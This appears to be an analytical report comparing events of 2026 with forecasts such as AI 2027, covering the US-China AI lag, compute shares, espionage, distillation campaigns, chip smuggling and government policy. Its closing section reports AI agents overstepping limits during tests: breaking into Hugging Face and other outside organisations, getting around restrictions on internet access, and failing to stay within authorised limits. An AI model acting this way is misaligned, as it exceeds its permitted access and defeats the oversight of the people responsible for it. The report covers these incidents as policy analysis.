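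China's overall lag has been steadier than its cyber lag. CAISI put the overall lag at eight months in April and six in June. An Epoch AI report later compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, with Claude Opus 5.5, from September, and found a gap of six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That roughly matches China's position in *AI 2027* before the theft of Agent-2.

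A model can also trail the leaders by only a few months in cyber ability and still be much weaker. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, which put it four months behind, but it scored 21 percent on a test of writing software exploits, while Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. The lag was short because the April jump was recent, and it would grow to a year if Chinese companies needed a year to match that jump.

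### Why one model can look both close and far behind

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It beat the best American models at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, a result Axios reported under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

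Kimi K3 did much worse than the strongest American models on cyber tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, while the American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, but Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 still outperformed GLM-5.2.

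The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the weak cyber results. Public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so their outputs would give a rival few working examples to imitate. If so, distillation would make a follower look closest to the leader in areas where the leader's public models answer freely. Neither institute tested this explanation.

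Easy tests also hide gaps, because when every strong model scores close to 100 percent, a better one can't score much higher. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and Mythos Preview scored 95 percent, a difference within the margin of error. But on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

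Headline percentages can mislead for the same reason. In October 2026, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 3 percent behind American ones on the LiveBench test (81.1 against 83.4), down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. A recent change in Artificial Analysis's method had put Chinese models slightly further behind. Neither percentage converts directly into months.

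Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model seemed only about two months behind, while CAISI found a lag of about eight months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it kept some of the benchmarks private.

American companies have the same incentive to do well on public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they lag, and calls this standard industry practice. In its view, Z.ai's scores are genuine, but GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than the leading American models.

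*How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap almost twofold. But private tests can exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own results.

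### Models that companies keep to themselves

OpenAI's o3 gives some idea of how much these lags would change if they were measured from companies' internal models, as they are in the scenarios. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release the version that Epoch tested until 16 April 2025, almost four months later.

If the lag behind o3 is counted from that model's announcement, Google's rises from 1.6 months to 5.5, xAI's from 2.8 to 6.6, and Anthropic's from 5.5 to 9.3. These longer lags cover the upper half of the three-to-nine-month range in *AI 2027*. No Chinese model had surpassed o3 by December 2025, so China's lag at that point would have been a year instead of eight months.

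The longer figures probably overstate the true gaps. OpenAI may have improved o3 between the announcement and the release, and its rivals also had their models for some time before releasing them. A fair comparison would need the date each company first had a model of that quality, but companies rarely publish those dates. The delay before release can also vary for political reasons. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

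### Shares of compute

Epoch AI recently estimated China's share of AI compute at about 11 percent, measured by power, which is close to the 12 percent in *AI 2027*. Its older estimate, for May 2025, put China at 15 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and the United States at about three quarters. The two estimates use different methods, so China's share may not have fallen. If Chinese chips do less work per watt than American ones, China's share of computing performance is lower than its share of power.

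Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *AI 2027* forecasts that the whole United States will have about 70 percent in late 2027, so the actual American share may already be larger than the forecast.

The story may also have set the world total too low. It gives China the equivalent of 3 million H100 chips in mid-2026, or 12 percent of the world total, which implies a total of 25 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year. If that was the total at the end of 2025 and it kept growing at that rate, the world would have had about 31 million by mid-2026, and China's 3 million would have been about 10 percent.

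Estimates based on where chips are or who owns them leave out the chips that companies rent. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has since tightened its rules on this. Before the rules were tightened, Chinese developers probably had access to more computing power than China's own share suggests.

The story has been less accurate about how China would use its share. It has DeepCent absorbing its domestic rivals by the summer of 2026, but that summer Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were still releasing competing models, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst described a price war and a need for more consolidation. No Chinese company therefore seems to have close to half the compute of the leading US company, whereas DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's.

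Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Z.ai nevertheless released a model in June 2026 that CAISI placed six months behind.

### Expert estimates and forecasts

Judgements about the present gap vary more than measurements of it. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggested around the same time that Chinese models had largely erased it. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese-language summary. For a company deciding whether to pause, a three-month lead would have very different consequences from a 12-month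 lead.

Forecasts of the gap are rarer. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November 2026 that China's lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to distil. Z.ai had reportedly delayed its next releases for lack of chips. Chinese-made chips may not make up the shortage soon. According to the article, Huawei's next AI chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's newest performs 50 quadrillion when running models.

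Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of compute will rise to around 15 percent by 2031, in line with unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* kept the share flat, but only through 2027.

A nine-month lag would be well within the range Epoch has measured since 2023, but shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

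## Reported theft, copying and government intervention

By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading AI model. *AI 2027* sets its theft in February 2027, so this does not count against its forecast. The lack of confirmation is also only weak evidence that no theft had happened, because the experts Dean consulted thought the US government might well take a month or more to detect one. More is known about leaked secrets, copied outputs and diverted chips, which can also reduce the leader's advantage.

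### Secrets

In the best-documented case, federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on 13 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. They charged him only under a law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing a court filing, that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

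The recorder was in the room for days before anyone found it. OpenAI has so far seen no sign that the engineer improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report. If prosecutors prove their case, it will show an attempt to record executives, but not that a government received anything. The spies in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* work for China, and nothing in this case points to China.

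Former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people told the Indian Express that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The five said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One of the newspaper's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

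In outside tests described by Lebanon24, a start-up reached Anthropic's internal messages in less than 12 hours, and a group of ethical hackers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours. A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that an intruder who reads internal messages can learn how a company trains its models, even without getting the weights.

These reports fit Dean's forecast that OpenBrain's secrets would still be at only security level 2 in December 2026, but they don't show whether his estimate of how many employees would be compromised is right. A security consultant told Mint that catching one person means "half a dozen" more are out there, but that is a guess.

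Secrets may also move between American companies. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and xAI has made a similar complaint. If the claims are true, they support AI Futures Project's view that American companies constantly learn from one another, which makes it harder for any of them to keep a long lead over the others.

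### What it would take to protect them

RAND's study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, helps explain why a microphone could matter. It lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain a company's methods. The specialists they consulted thought that spying through people and exploiting weak procedures would be highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

The study's main recommendation is to divide knowledge into compartments. At level 2, a company informally limits information to people who need it. At level 3, it sets up formal compartments and enforces them with technical controls. By level 4, a spy who gets a job at the company should be able to learn about only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This makes work harder for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

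The first two levels cost little, and level 3 resembles what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might be impossible without government help. Some of the specialists with a cybersecurity background doubted that shielded rooms and other physical defences were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. The specialists largely agreed that strong security would be expensive, but disagreed on whether the secrets justified the expense.

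This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies would need the government's help to keep their methods from a determined state, but RAND gives no figure to support his guess that good security would reduce a project's speed by only 10 percent. The study would be a poor basis for such a figure anyway, because only one of its 20 specialists was an expert in AI research.

The study also casts doubt on the timetable in *AI 2027*, where Dean has the protection of OpenBrain's secrets rise from level 2 to level 5 in 18 months at most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the buildings needed for level 5 can alone take years, because they require special construction and official approval. Unless a company had started preparing well before 2027, its secrets would probably stay exposed for longer than they do in the story.

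### Copying through a model's outputs

American accusations of distillation are much more specific than those of espionage. They began in early 2025, when OpenAI said it had been banning accounts it suspected of distilling its models and was investigating DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026).

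In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, in a memo quoted in TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*. He blamed no company in the quoted passage, but in July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026).

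The most detailed account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. The three American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The table gives their claims about five of the companies. The sixth, Z.ai, had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

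| Company | Period | American models it allegedly distilled | Its own models that allegedly benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Many, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
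| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4 |

None of the six companies immediately responded to Shepard's requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for a later version of V3, in which case the agencies have the period wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every detail as established.

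It is also hard to tell how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Billions of tokens would be a very small share of the trillions used to train a large model, but a small amount of data from a much better model can help far more than its volume suggests, especially late in training. Fable 5 was new in June 2026 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot would have had only a few weeks to use Fable 5. That might have been enough to improve the final stages of Kimi K3's training, but hardly enough to build the whole model from Fable 5's outputs.

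American companies also copy each other. Engadget reports that when OpenAI announced it was withdrawing its models from the coding company Cursor, it pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models.

These events therefore support the assumption, most important in Anthropic's scenarios, that followers learn from a leader's public models. They do not show that stopping distillation would add a year to the American lead. *AI 2027* gives distillation a small role because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself from early 2027. Real companies, however, were still selling most of their best models.

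### Chips in other countries

In *AI 2027*, China smuggles in 450,000 Nvidia chips in the year to mid-2026. The largest real smuggling case under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. American officials opened an inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation, but no charges had been reported when the Commerce Department blacklisted the company in November 2026.

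According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), a former Megaspeed executive reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, or two thirds of the number smuggled in the story. But nobody has said publicly what share of the chips, if any, reached China.

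The blacklisting proves little about smuggling, because officials based it on a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were diverting chips or might do so. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that the US government gave no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed says it takes export rules extremely seriously.

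The practical effect of blacklisting Megaspeed is also in dispute. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who thinks the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan and the government left out a designation that would have extended the listing to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware responds that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips, and that officials will now deny Megaspeed licences by default.

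Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, from training advanced models on American chips in someone else's data centre. Chip exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the commerce secretary sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies such as Google and Microsoft are exempt for their own data centres in those countries.

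The rule moves policy towards Anthropic's favourable scenario, after the US had loosened its chip controls. *AI 2027* assumed that the US would enforce chip controls poorly. That assumption looks right for the period before November, since American officials thought they had a gap to close, but it may not hold for 2027. Any effect on China's lag will take time to appear, because chips already abroad will keep running and companies have 90 days to obtain licences for sales in progress.

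### Government control

In both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, the American government eventually brings the leading AI companies together. It had not done so by the autumn of 2026. On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

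The government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a video published in July with Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). Export controls can delay a leader's sales and, if they cut off a rival's access to a model, prevent the rival from distilling it. They need not affect how the leader uses the model in-house, so they may reduce its visible lead without reducing its research lead.

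The companies disagree about what the government should do next. After Kimi K3 came out, the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, and Beijing threatened reprisals. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, urged Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic's chief executive did not sign the appeal. He said his company had never wanted a ban on open models, but he called for strong chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to hamper Chinese competitors that threaten its business.

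A merger would need far more agreement than this. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the trailing companies do not sue. In reality, Alibaba sued the Pentagon over a blacklist, and in a first ruling in October 2026 a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions. American companies would have at least as good a chance of delaying a forced sale of their data centres.

These events do not contradict the forecasts of a government takeover, because Aschenbrenner expected his project by 2028 and the merger in *AI 2027* happens in November 2027. But the government has chosen weaker measures first. A serious shock could quickly push it to stronger ones. The Commerce Department issued its November chip rule without the usual notice and public comment, under a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies.

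The US and China made diplomatic progress sooner than *AI 2027* assumed. In that scenario, China's proposal for arms control fails in 2027. In September 2026 the US announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China was only about six months behind at the time, so the talks began without the large American lead that Anthropic recommends. Neither country agreed to slow its research, and whether they could agree on limits remains untested.

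### How companies used their leads

Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw a team in their games delay its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern. Real companies delayed theirs for that reason several times in 2026.

In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It held back its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks and described the decision in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

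A second halt followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. The company paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

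OpenAI paused while American rivals were close behind or ahead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week as the September halt. The pauses are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, that no company can stop while a competitor is near. But they were mostly short or partial. OpenBrain's safety work in the slowdown ending takes about three months, and a two-week pause would use up only half of the one-month lead in Veld's version. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far ahead its internal models were, so outsiders can't tell what share of its lead it gave up.

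OpenAI and Anthropic also had clearer evidence than OpenBrain's committee has in the story. They were responding to things their models had already done, while the committee has to decide from ambiguous tests. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would stop on suspicion alone.

The companies openly described competition as a constraint. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' game reasons similarly. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, likewise wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity" for security, The Indian Express reported.

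In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. With one major competitor unconvinced, a company that paused for months would still have given up some of its lead.
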